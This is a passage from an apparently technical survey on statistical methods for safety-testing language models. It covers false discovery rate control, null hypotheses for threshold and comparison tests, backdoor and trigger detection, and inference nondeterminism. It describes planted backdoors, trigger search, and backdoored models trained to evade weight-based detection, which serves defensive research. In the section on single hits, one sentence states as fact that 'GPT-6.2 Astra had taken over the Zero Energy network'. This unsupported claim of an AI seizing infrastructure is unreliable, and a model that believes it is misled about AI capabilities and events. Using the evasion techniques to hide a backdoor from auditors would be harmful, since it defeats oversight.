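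Stopping early can push the FDR above its target α even when the p-values are independent within each round and each probe's p-value is valid at any stopping time. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (De Heide, 2026) constructs an example with two harmless probes, given here for α = 10%. There is a 5% chance that probe A has a p-value of 0.05 in round one and a separate 5% chance that probe B has one in round two, but the two never happen together. If neither happens, each probe independently has a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.10 in round three. BH flags a probe if its p-value is 0.05, or both probes if both p-values are 0.10. A tester who stops at the first flag has an FDR of 10.2%.

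The excess here is tiny. The example does not contradict the theorems above, which assume either that the probes' whole histories are independent or that their dependence takes a specific form. But de Heide thinks the conditions BH would need under more general stopping rules are "probably very strong and unrealistic".

### Applying BH to e-values

The e-BH procedure avoids these conditions by using e-values. The tester finds the largest k for which at least k probes have an e-value of M/(αk) or more, and flags those probes. With 1,000 probes and α = 10%, flagging a single probe requires an e-value of 10,000, while flagging 100 probes requires an e-value of 100 for each. In the 1% probe from the previous section, a tester who bets on a 10% hit rate reaches a wealth of 100 after just under 40 runs on average if the true rate is 10%.

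As a calculation, this is the same as applying BH to p-values of 1/e. The difference is that e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence, without the Benjamini-Yekutieli penalty. Wang and Ramdas give a short proof. Suppose there are R flags. Each false flag adds 1/R to the false share. The flagged probe has an e-value E of at least M/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/M. Adding these up gives

false share ≤ (α/M) × (sum of the e-values of all harmless probes).

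Each harmless probe's e-value averages at most 1, so the sum of these e-values averages at most the number of harmless probes. The FDR is therefore at most α times the fraction of all probes that are harmless. This bound holds even when the e-values depend on each other, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

The proof also bounds the FDR when e-values are slightly wrong. If the harmless probes' e-values average up to 1.2, the FDR is at most 12% for a target of 10%. Wang and Ramdas know of no equally simple result for BH.

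The main disadvantage of e-values is that they often have less power than p-values when the p-values' assumptions hold. The choice of bets also matters more. The wealth of a binomial mixture with c = 0.02 can never exceed 50, so with 1,000 probes and α = 10% the mixture is useless unless there are more than 200 flags. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes newer methods that recover some power, including one that improves on BH under PRDS.

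### How other probes can leak information

*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the false discovery rate may not be controlled when a tester runs an e-process for each probe, applies e-BH after every round, and stops whenever the list of flags looks good. An e-process built from one probe's data is guaranteed to be valid only for stopping rules that use that probe's data alone. A tester who sees every probe's results can use all of them to decide when to stop, and another probe's data may help predict the first probe's later results.

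Their example uses a fair coin. The tester bets on heads, so each head multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each tail multiplies it by 0.5. A second probe uses the same tosses but is one toss ahead. After the first toss, the tester looks at the second probe and continues only if the next toss will be heads.

| First two tosses | Tosses used | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2 | 2.25 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 1.5 |
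| Tails, heads | 2 | 0.75 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | 0.5 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average wealth is 1.25 even though the coin is fair. The same thing could happen if a developer graded one set of stored transcripts for two related behaviours, and graded one behaviour a transcript ahead of the other. A hit for the behaviour graded first would suggest that the next result for the other would also be a hit.

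Wang and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. In each round, the tester knows the set-up, such as the prompt, before observing the results for all the probes. Given the set-up, these results must be independent of everything in earlier rounds. Results within the same round can depend on each other in any way, and the tester can use all the earlier results to choose the next set-up. So a developer can grade each new transcript for 30 behaviours, provided all 30 probes receive their results in the same round. The condition is unnecessary if the probes' data are completely independent. A later section discusses which features of language models can violate it.

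*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) states its guarantee with the necessary requirement that all the e-processes be valid with respect to the same shared history.

If there is a leak, dividing 1 by the wealth still gives a valid p-value for each probe, by Ville's inequality. The tester is then in effect applying BH to p-values with unknown dependence. With 1,000 probes, this can multiply the FDR by at most about 7.5, so a 10% target could become 75% in the worst case.

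A tester who cannot rule out leaks can use an adjuster, a function that lowers the highest wealth so far by enough that the result is an e-value under any stopping rule. With the adjuster 0.1 × (highest wealth)^0.9, for example, the tester needs a wealth of about 2,150 to reach an adjusted value of 100. At a 10% hit rate, this takes about 60 runs on average in the 1% probe, compared with just under 40 without the adjuster.

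### Keeping flags when wealth falls

Unlike BH with anytime-valid p-values, e-BH can withdraw a flag, because it uses each probe's current wealth as the e-value, and wealth can fall. Suppose there are two probes and α = 10%. Flagging one probe then requires an e-value of at least 20, and flagging both requires at least 10 each. With e-values of 12 and 11, both probes are flagged. If another run lowers the second probe's e-value to 8, both lose their flags, even though the evidence on the first probe has not changed.

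*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) argues that collecting more data should never make a researcher lose a discovery. One way to ensure this is to use each probe's highest wealth so far. This controls the FDR if the probes are independent, because the tester is then applying BH to valid independent p-values. Under general dependence, the FDR can exceed the target. In the paper's example with two harmless probes, it is about 1.08 times the target. The paper therefore recommends adjusters, which guarantee that flags stay in place under any dependence, though they appreciably reduced power in the paper's simulations.

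A safety screen can avoid losing flags with less testing if the tester stops running each probe as soon as it is flagged, which fixes the probe's e-value. When k probes are flagged, each has an e-value of at least M/(αk), which is enough to keep all k flags whatever happens to the other probes. The FDR guarantee still holds, provided that the e-processes are valid for stopping rules that use data from the whole screen.

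Freezing flagged probes does not help with probes that come close to being flagged and then fall back, a case Tavyrikov and colleagues also describe. In the two-probe screen, the e-values might be 15 and 8 after one round and 8 and 15 after the next. Neither round produces a flag, but a tester who had paused the first probe at 15 would have flagged both. Which probes e-BH flags therefore depends on which ones the tester continues.

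Developers may also want to add new probes partway through. De Heide extends the theory to this case, but for a broad class of methods that work under any dependence, the tester has to give every probe a fixed weight. The weights of all the probes that might ever arrive can add up to at most 1, so the probes cannot all have the same weight if the list has no end.

### Sharing control runs

For comparison nulls, the proofs by Fischer and colleagues assume that the tester generates separate controls for each candidate. With ten thousand candidate triggers, comparing them all with the same harmless strings would take much less computation. But sharing controls makes the p-values dependent, because a set of controls with unusually few hits makes every candidate look suspicious.

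*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem for a control set of fixed size. Each p-value comes from the candidate's rank among the n shared controls, as in the classical Monte Carlo test. It proved that these p-values are positively dependent in the PRDS sense, so BH controls the FDR. The correlation between any two harmless candidates' p-values is only 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001 with 1,000 controls.

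Small correlations can still add up. Bates and colleagues studied a test that combines all the p-values to check whether any candidate is unusual. With three times as many candidates as controls, its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 20.5%. BH avoids this problem, but only on average over the control sets a tester might draw. A developer who draws one unlucky set and reuses it for every screen may get too many false flags each time. Bates and colleagues also offer stricter p-values that are valid for most individual control sets but have somewhat less power.

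These results do not cover a screen in which the shared control set grows and candidates drop out. E-values can handle some versions of that problem. In De Heide's example, each round has a new result for each candidate and one new control result that all candidates share. The comparisons are strongly correlated, but the e-processes remain valid for stopping rules that use the whole screen, because each new bet is fair given everything that has happened so far.

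The ranking tests from the previous section are different, because the candidate's score stays fixed while the controls change. Suppose 1,000 harmless candidates face the same first control, and only ten beat it. The betting game assumes each of those ten has a one in three chance of losing the next draw. But a tester who sees the other results knows they are in the top 1% of candidates, so their true chance of losing is about 1%. Continuing only with these ten would raise the average wealth above 1, which is a leak of the kind Wang and colleagues describe. When candidates share controls and tests can stop early, the safe choices are the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure or e-BH with an adjuster.

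### What a 10% FDR allows

The FDR is an average over many screens. If all the probes are harmless and independent, BH at 10% may produce no flags in 90% of screens and only false flags in the other 10%. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, covers a stricter standard called false discovery exceedance control, which limits the chance that the share of false flags in a screen exceeds a chosen value. For example, a developer could require at most a 5% chance that more than a tenth of the flags are false.

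An FDR guarantee also weights all flags equally. If a screen has 200 true flags and a 10% false share, about 22 of its 222 flags are false, and those may all be on the probes that matter most.

Suppose 200 probes test for minor style faults that the model has and that are easy to detect, and 800 test for dangerous capabilities that it does not have. With independent p-values, BH at 10% flags the 200 style probes and about 17 of the others. The FDR is 8%, below the target, but every flag for a dangerous capability is false. The style flags raise the BH limit to about 0.022, and about 2% of the capability probes have p-values below that by chance. *Simultaneous inference* (2008) explains that the false discovery rate of a combined analysis is a mixture of the rates in the separate classes, so the overall rate can be low even when the rate in one class is high.

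The developer can avoid this by applying BH separately to the 800 dangerous-capability probes. Since all of these are harmless in the example, the chance of any false flags among them would be at most 10%. But if the model did have a single dangerous capability, its probe would need a p-value of 0.000125 to be flagged, compared with about 0.022 in the combined screen. With the Besag-Clifford p-value and h = 10, a candidate without losses would need about 80,000 draws to reach 0.000125, compared with about 450 to reach 0.022.

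BH requires the developer to choose such groups before seeing the results, but e-BH lets the developer choose afterwards. Its proof only requires each flag the developer keeps to have an e-value of at least M/(αk), where k is the number of flags kept. For a 10% FDR in a screen of 1,000 probes, keeping 210 flags requires each to have an e-value of about 48. If the developer wants the same FDR for only the ten most serious flags, each of the ten needs an e-value of at least 1,000.

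## What can the null hypothesis be for a language model?

The guarantees in the previous two sections limit flags on probes whose null hypothesis is true, but a developer mainly wants to avoid flags on harmless models. A badly chosen null hypothesis can be false for a harmless model, and the guarantees then do not apply. This risk differs between threshold nulls and comparison nulls.

### Setting a limit on the hit rate

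A threshold null is the hypothesis that the hit rate over a stated distribution of prompts is at most some number p0. The distribution is part of the hypothesis because a model's hit rate can vary greatly from one set of prompts to another. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports on a tool built by the company PRISM Eval that rewrites prompts to get harmful responses. A few rounds of rewriting raised the prompts' effectiveness from 8% to 78%. A model could therefore meet a 10% limit on the original prompts and far exceed it on the rewritten ones.

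The tester also has to draw the prompts at random. Suppose a probe has 50 prompts, and the model always misbehaves on one of them and never on the others. If the tester draws a random prompt for each run, the chance of a hit is 2% every time. If the tester goes through the prompts in a fixed order, the chance is 100% when that prompt comes up, and a bet against a 2% limit is no longer fair.

Statistics cannot determine p0. MLCommons uses an absolute limit for its top grade, "Excellent", which requires at most 0.1% unsafe responses. None of the systems it tested had reached that level. The other grades depend on how a system compares with a reference, the worse of the two best-scoring small open models. A system with at least three times the reference's rate of unsafe responses gets "Poor". Both standards reflect what current models can achieve, and the relative one becomes stricter as open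 models improve.

A developer could instead base the limit on how much harm it would allow. If a model has a million relevant conversations a day, a 1% limit allows 10,000 hits a day, which may be acceptable for rudeness but not for dangerous medical advice. The developer should set the limit before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one just above the observed rate. The limit also affects the p-value, which for two hits in 100 runs is 0.26 with a limit of 1% and 0.005 with a limit of 0.1%.

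The null hypothesis can also be that the model is unsafe. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) assume that a model's failure rate is at or above the user's limit, and certify the model if they can reject this assumption. A model with too few runs to reject it stays uncertified, whereas in a screen for dangers a model with too few runs stays unflagged.

### When one hit is enough

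If p0 is zero, the null hypothesis is that the model never shows the tested behavior. One true positive refutes this, so the tester needs no p-value. Questions about capabilities often have this form. For example, once GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the Zero Energy network, nobody needed a statistical test to show that it could.

However, a recorded hit may be a grader's mistake. Suppose a grader records a hit in 90% of runs that contain the behaviour and in 2% of runs that do not. Feng and colleagues give the formula for converting a limit on the true rate into a limit on the recorded rate:

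recorded limit = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × p0.

With this grader, a true limit of 1% becomes a recorded limit of 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01, or about 2.9%. A true limit of zero becomes 2%, because the grader still records a hit in about 2% of runs when the model never misbehaves. So the null hypothesis "the model never does this" becomes an ordinary threshold null, that the recorded rate is at most 2%, unless a person confirms hits by reading the transcripts.

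According to *AILuminate*, grader error was the largest source of error that MLCommons observed. MLCommons had tuned its grader to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so the grader overcounted them. The same grader scored the reference models, which removed much of the overcounting's effect on the grades.

Comparisons in general have the advantage that a true null stays true despite errors like those of the grader above, because two models with the same true rate get the same recorded rate on average. The disadvantage is that real differences look smaller. True rates of 3% and 1% become recorded rates of 4.6% and 2.9%, which reduces the ratio between them from 3 to 1.6.

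### Ranking a suspicious string

Under a comparison null, the candidate behaves like harmless controls, so the tester does not have to choose a limit. This is useful when testing for backdoors, because the tester may not know how much insecure code a model normally writes.

Suppose the suspicious string in the earlier coding example is a two-word phrase at the start of the prompt. The tester runs the model on ten programming tasks with the phrase and counts the insecure programs. The tester then repeats this on the same tasks with 99 random two-word phrases, for a total of 1,000 runs. If the suspicious phrase gives seven insecure programs and no random phrase gives more than three, the suspicious phrase ranks first of 100 and the p-value is 0.01.

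If there is no backdoor, the 100 counts have to be exchangeable, meaning that someone who saw only the counts would have no better than a 1 in 100 chance of picking out the suspicious phrase. This requires the same tasks, settings, grader and number of runs for every phrase. The counts do not have to be independent, so difficult tasks that raise all of them are not a problem.

The safest way to get exchangeability is to choose the candidate at random. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. To find out whether a model was trained on an article, the publisher ranks the article's number against other possible numbers by how well the model predicts each one. If the model wasn't trained on the article, the number has at most a 1% chance of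 ranking in the top 1%. This is true for any model, because the publisher drew the number independently of the model.

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses random choice to detect models that trained on a benchmark's test questions. It adds trigger phrases to some of the questions and pairs each phrase with a randomly chosen answer option. A model that trained on the questions learns these pairings. With ten options, a clean model, meaning one that didn't train on the questions, has a 10% chance of matching a given pairing. Two of the five clean models matched when there was only one pairing. With eight pairings, a clean model's chance of matching at least seven is less than one in a million.

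Testers don't pick a suspected trigger phrase at random, so they have to assume that it is exchangeable with the random phrases they compare it to. This assumption fails if the phrase affects the model for some reason other than a backdoor. For example, "Quick draft:" might make a model write careless code without any backdoor. It would then rank first among random phrases, and the tester would be right to reject the null hypothesis but wrong to infer a backdoor. Controls with a similar meaning, such as "Rough sketch:", would be more informative.

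Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for a similar mismatch. Those studies compared texts that a model might have trained on with texts written after its training ended. But the newer texts mention newer events, so they may be harder for a model to predict whether or not it trained on the older ones.

### Candidates found by search

Many candidate triggers come from algorithms that search for strings with a strong effect on the model. Such a string is not exchangeable with random strings, even if the model has no backdoor. Suppose an algorithm tries 1,000 harmless strings and reports the one with the highest score, which the tester then compares with 99 random strings of the same kind. Each of the 1,099 strings is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability that the reported string beats all 99 random strings and gets a p-value of 0.01 is 1,000/1,099, or about 91%.

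Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CSO-LLM* how this happens in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor that made the model call negative reviews positive if the prompt contained "Tell me seriously". They then searched for three-token strings with the same effect (a token is a word or part of a word). They scored each string by the average probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", so the maximum score was 1. The best string scored 0.999 on the backdoored model and 0.997 on a clean one. Words such as "masterpiece" push a review towards "positive" even without a backdoor, and the real trigger ranked only 1,892nd.

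One remedy is to test the reported string on fresh data. Madras and colleagues spend half their budget on the search and the other half on new queries for the candidates it finds. This removes the effect of luck in the search. If 1,000 strings all have a true hit rate of 1% and the algorithm runs each ten times, there is a 99% chance that at least one string gets two or more hits. In fresh runs, that string's expected hit rate is still 1%. Fresh data are enough for a threshold null, because the string is fixed before the new runs begin.

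New reviews are not enough for a comparison with random strings if some harmless strings really do have larger effects than others. "Masterpiece", for example, will sway the model on new reviews too. The controls then have to go through the same search. The tester could also search 19 clean models and compare the best string from the suspect model with the best string from each of them. The search by Li and colleagues that recovers actual triggers took about 23 hours per model on one graphics processor, so searching 19 clean models would take another 18 days.

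Li and colleagues use the suspect model's other classes as controls, so they don't need clean models. In a model that sorts questions into seven topics, they search for the best string for each topic and check whether the highest of the seven scores is unusually high. They estimate the distribution of harmless scores from the other six scores. If 99% of that distribution lies below the highest score, the p-value is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 0.06, which is the chance that the highest of six harmless scores would be at least that extreme.

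With the plain score, this test flagged all ten clean models. The topics were not exchangeable, even though each went through the same search, because some have words that point to them much more strongly than others. Li and colleagues then penalised strings that push the model towards a topic's natural features. With this penalty, the test flagged one of the ten clean models and caught nine or ten of the ten backdoored models in each of four settings.

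### Comparing whole models

A tester can also treat an entire model as the candidate and use clean models as the controls. A p-value of 0.05 still requires at least 19 controls, and screening many suspect models would require far more.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison for image classifiers. A consumer authority gives a company a dataset and a training recipe, and the company returns a trained model. The authority trains its own clean models with the same data and recipe, changing only the random seeds. If the company was honest, its model came from the same process, so it is reasonable to treat it as exchangeable with the clean models. The authority also trains some backdoored models and uses them to choose a cut-off, so the method gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a p-value.

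Few testers could afford to retrain a large language model even once. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests a null hypothesis for which controls can be made without retraining. The hypothesis is that two models started from separate random weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A network's internal units have no natural order, so shuffling one model's units gives a copy that standard training was equally likely to produce. If the two models are unrelated, the first should resemble the second no more than its shuffled copies do. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models.

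These copies are useless for a behavioural probe because shuffling the units does not change the model's outputs. Anyone looking for a backdoor still needs clean models produced by training.

### A clean model with a different learning rate

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) shows what can go wrong when the clean models differ from the suspect in a way unrelated to the backdoor. The study looked for triggers in small language models without running the suspects. The models were fine-tunes, which are copies of an existing model that receive further training, in this case to answer questions about capital cities. In the backdoored ones, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

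Khilar subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect model and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token. A model trained to respond to "ledger" should have a high score for that token. But the raw scores mostly reflect the original model, and the scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for every pair among at least five clean fine-tunes, then expresses each of the suspect's scores as the number of standard deviations above the clean average for that token.

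Across two model families, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. To decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, Khilar compares the model's highest score over all tokens and early layers with the highest score from any of several held-out clean models. Khilar rightly runs the same search on the clean models as on the suspect model.

If a suspect model is clean and exchangeable with n other clean models, it has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring above all of them. This guarantee is weak when n is small. For one family of models, Khilar had only one clean model to set the threshold, so the guaranteed upper limit on the false-flag rate was 50%.

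Two clean models failed the test, with scores of 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weights had moved less than those of the clean controls, and subtracting the reference left an unusual pattern. The null hypothesis that these models were exchangeable with the controls was false, but they had no backdoors.

Khilar then rescaled the weight changes to a typical size for clean models before subtracting. With this correction, the test flagged none of the six clean models, down from two, and still detected all 50 backdoored models. Six models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since even a test that flags 39% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in six. The six also include the two models that revealed the problem. Rescaling corrects only for the size of the weight changes, and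 clean models could differ from the controls in other ways.

More data does not solve this problem. If a harmless candidate really differs from the controls, more runs or controls only make the test more likely to flag it. FDR control does not help either, because it counts a flag as false only if the null hypothesis is true. A screen could meet its 10% target while most of its flags were caused by unusual learning rates.

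The tester can match the controls more closely to the suspect, as Berta and colleagues do, or include clean models trained at a range of learning rates, though the second option raises the threshold and may hide weaker backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead train a clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. In one test, the difference between the models on prompts that triggered a backdoor was about 40 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The controls in this method are ordinary prompts instead of clean models, so an innocent prompt could still stand out if it is unlike anything in the training set.

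For behavioural probes, the tester can build a tolerance into the null hypothesis. Suppose a developer runs the new and old versions of a model on the same prompts and keeps only the prompts on which exactly one version produces a hit. If the two versions behave alike, the new one produces half of these hits on average. If its odds of a hit are up to 1.5 times those of the old version, it produces at most 1.5/2.5, or 60%, on average. The developer can bet against a limit of 60%, as in the 1% probe, and small, harmless changes will not lead to a flag.

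None of these remedies stops an attacker from making a backdoored model look like the controls. When Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the trigger's score low, the method no longer ranked a trigger token first in any of them, although the backdoors worked as well as before.

### Matching the null hypothesis to the danger

The table gives a reasonable starting point for the three main kinds of probe.

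| Kind of probe | Null hypothesis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model never succeeds, or succeeds in at most a stated share of runs | Finding prompts and tools that bring out the capability |
| Behavioural tendency | The hit rate is at most p0, or the model behaves like an earlier version | Justifying p0 and allowing for grader errors |
| Backdoor | The candidate behaves like harmless strings or clean models | Finding controls that are exchangeable with the candidate |

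Comparing a new model with an older one is a poor way to test for dangerous capabilities. If last year's model could already break into company networks, a new model that does so equally often would look normal. An absolute limit avoids this problem, and a single confirmed success may be enough evidence for a developer.

For behavioural tendencies, the choice of null hypothesis depends on what the developer needs to decide. A threshold null suits deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A comparison null is better for finding out whether a particular change caused a problem, such as whether training on stories of sabotage makes a model give more harmful advice.

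A backdoor scan can use both kinds of null hypothesis. The tester first ranks thousands of strings against controls to find suspicious ones, without needing to know how often the model normally misbehaves. Once a string stands out, the tester knows what behaviour to look for and can set a limit on how often it occurs. The tester then runs the model again with that string to test whether the rate exceeds the limit. Because this second test uses fresh runs, it is valid however the tester found the string.

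## Which properties of language models break the guarantees?

Random outputs do not by themselves invalidate any of the tests described so far. A threshold null is a claim about the probability of misbehaviour, so it already allows for a model that misbehaves only sometimes. Under a comparison null, the candidate's score stays exchangeable with the controls' scores if the tester runs them all in the same way, with fresh randomness each time, because luck is then as likely to favour a control as the candidate.

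Randomness does reduce power. Suppose a trigger makes a model write insecure code 20% of the time, while harmless strings do so 1% of the time. If the tester runs each string once, the trigger produces no insecure code four times out of five, and a second tester who repeats the screen may well get a different result. With 20 runs per string, the trigger has a 79% chance of producing insecure code at least three times, compared with about 0.1% for a harmless string. But every control then needs 20 runs too, so a comparison with 99 controls takes 2,000 runs instead of 100.

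Giving the extra runs only to the candidate would break exchangeability. If a harmless candidate gets 20 runs and each control gets one, a single hit gives the candidate an average of 0.05, which is higher than the average of any control without a hit. With this allocation, the candidate has about a 7% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01.

Using only the worst of several candidate runs also makes the p-value invalid. Suppose a grader scores each run for severity, and the tester compares the highest of five candidate scores with one score from each of 99 controls. If the candidate is harmless, each of the 104 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 is 5/104, or 4.8%. The comparison is valid only if the tester also uses the worst of five runs for every control. Searching for the candidate string causes a similar problem, as the previous section explained.

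*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much chance affects refusals by testing four open models on 876 harmful requests, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority of five runs on 90.3% of requests at temperature 1 and 98.7% at temperature 0.

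### Why temperature zero does not remove the randomness

At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most probable token, but rounding and batching can still change its output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends partly on the batch's size. A prompt's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

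The variation in a model's output comes from changes in the server's batch, which a user cannot see or control. When the server repeats exactly the same batch, the calculations that produce the output give identical results. This contradicts the common explanation that the variation comes from the parallel parts of a graphics processor finishing in an unpredictable order.

The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, but "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can diverge.

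Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The effect can be large in models that reason at length before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy was the same in all of them.

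Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the tokens a small model chose when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. Batching changed 320 of 32,640 choices in one 16-bit format, 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and none in 32-bit. Processing each text alone a second time never changed a choice.

A quick check can miss nondeterminism caused by batching. In another of their experiments, batching had no effect on 512-token texts but affected about 54% of steps in 384-token texts at some batch sizes. A tester who tried only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

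Rounding also affects outputs at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that it mainly shifts the probabilities of tokens with a 10% to 90% chance of being next. This adds a little noise to outputs that are already random.

### Can batching change a safety result?

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching changes refusals at temperature 0. In three small models, batching changed the automatic scorer's label on 0.51% of safety runs and 0.14% of capability runs. But a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real, which suggests a true rate of about 0.16% over the full set. In most of the other 46, the scorer had misread a refusal with different wording.

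A larger study in the same paper, also scored automatically, found rates from 0% to 2.39% across 15 models. It found no general tendency for safety answers to change more than others. Refusals tended to change more in models whose text changed more under batching, with a correlation of 0.91.

Kadadekar then reran 55 cases that had already seemed sensitive to batching. The labels changed in 22 cases with the standard software and in none with batch-invariant software, which keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. The order of additions therefore caused the changes, but 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how common they are, because Kadadekar chose these cases for their sensitivity.

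For most probes, an effect of this size matters much less than the randomness of sampling. It could still bias a comparison if the tester ran the candidate alone and the controls in large batches. The tester can prevent this by mixing candidate and control runs in the same batches. A developer should also test the model with the batch settings and software that users will get, as Kadadekar recommends.

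### What determinism costs, and what it is good for

Batch-invariant software made all 1,000 answers in the Feynman experiment identical. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, the software increased the time to generate 1,000 short outputs from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *Vosti* (2026) reports that SGLang, a similar program called vLLM and the Chinese company DeepSeek have added related modes to production software.

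Deterministic modes can slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could force a whole batch onto slower software, cutting the batch's throughput by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates text at full speed, checks it with a deterministic calculation and redoes any part that differs.

Another option is to use 32-bit numbers, which take about twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues reduce the memory use by storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to give its top token a clearer lead over the others, but this removed only 35% of the changes and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

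Most of these options require control over the server. A tester who uses a model through a company's interface usually cannot choose the number format or batch size.

Determinism helps a tester reproduce a transcript or find out why a run went wrong, but it does not make a statistical test more valid. It can even mislead a tester about how much evidence there is, because 100 runs of one prompt on a fully deterministic system give the same information as one run. Temperature 0 may also hide the behaviour the tester is looking for, because a model that gives a harmful answer 20% of the time at temperature 1 might never give it at temperature 0. If users will get random outputs, the tester should usually test random outputs.

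### Repeated prompts

Running the same prompt several times can break the guarantee for a threshold null. Suppose a model always misbehaves on 1% of prompts and never on the others. Its overall hit rate is 1%, so the null hypothesis that the rate is at most 1% is true. The tester draws one prompt at random, runs it ten times and bets on a 10% hit rate, as in the earlier example. If the model misbehaves on that prompt, each hit multiplies the tester's wealth by 10, so ten hits multiply it by ten billion.

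The bet is fair only if the chance of a hit stays at or below 1% whatever the earlier results were. Here, after one hit, the tester knows that every repeat of that prompt will also be a hit.

If the tester draws ten prompts and runs each ten times, the chance of drawing at least one bad prompt is 9.6%, and a bad prompt anywhere among the ten gives the model a false flag. With 100 fresh prompts, the chance of a false flag was 2.2%. Correcting for multiple tests does not help, because the wealth in these cases reaches at least 1.9 million. In a screen with 950 such harmless probes, about 91 would get false flags, all with p-values below one in a million.

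Real models are less extreme, but their hits still cluster. In Larsen's data, models fully complied with copyright requests 46% of the time. Labels were unstable for 89% of the copyright requests and for none of the self-harm requests. A tester who happened to draw a few copyright requests and repeated them would greatly overestimate how often the model complies with harmful requests in general.

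Shuffling the runs does not solve the problem, because the final wealth from this bet depends only on the numbers of hits and misses, not their order. Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, makes the same point about tests of whether models can read stock-price charts. Charts of one asset from the same period are related, so Wang recommends betting once on the average result for each group of related charts.

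The same method works for repeated prompts. The tester runs a prompt ten times, calculates the share of hits, X, and uses it in the earlier formula, 1 + 9.09(X − 0.01). A prompt that produces a hit every time now multiplies the wealth by 10 once instead of ten times. If the tester draws prompts at random and the null hypothesis is true, X averages at most 1%, so the bet is fair no matter how strongly the ten runs depend on each other.

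Testers should usually draw a new prompt for every run, because 100 runs on 100 prompts give a better estimate of the overall hit rate than 100 runs on ten. Repeating a prompt makes sense mainly when it takes a lot of work to prepare, as when it requires a simulated company network. If the prompts come from a fixed list, the tester should allow the same prompt to be drawn more than once. Otherwise, if a list of 100 prompts contains one bad prompt and the first 99 runs are misses, the last run is certain to be a hit.

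Repeated prompts are less of a problem in a ranking test, as long as the candidate and every control get the same prompts the same number of times.

### Changes during testing

A provider can change a model during a test without changing its name. Facchini (2026) calls this version drift in *Auditing a Moving Target*. In the study, models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. Under the same name, that model still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as much. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and broke that promise in both cases Facchini could check.

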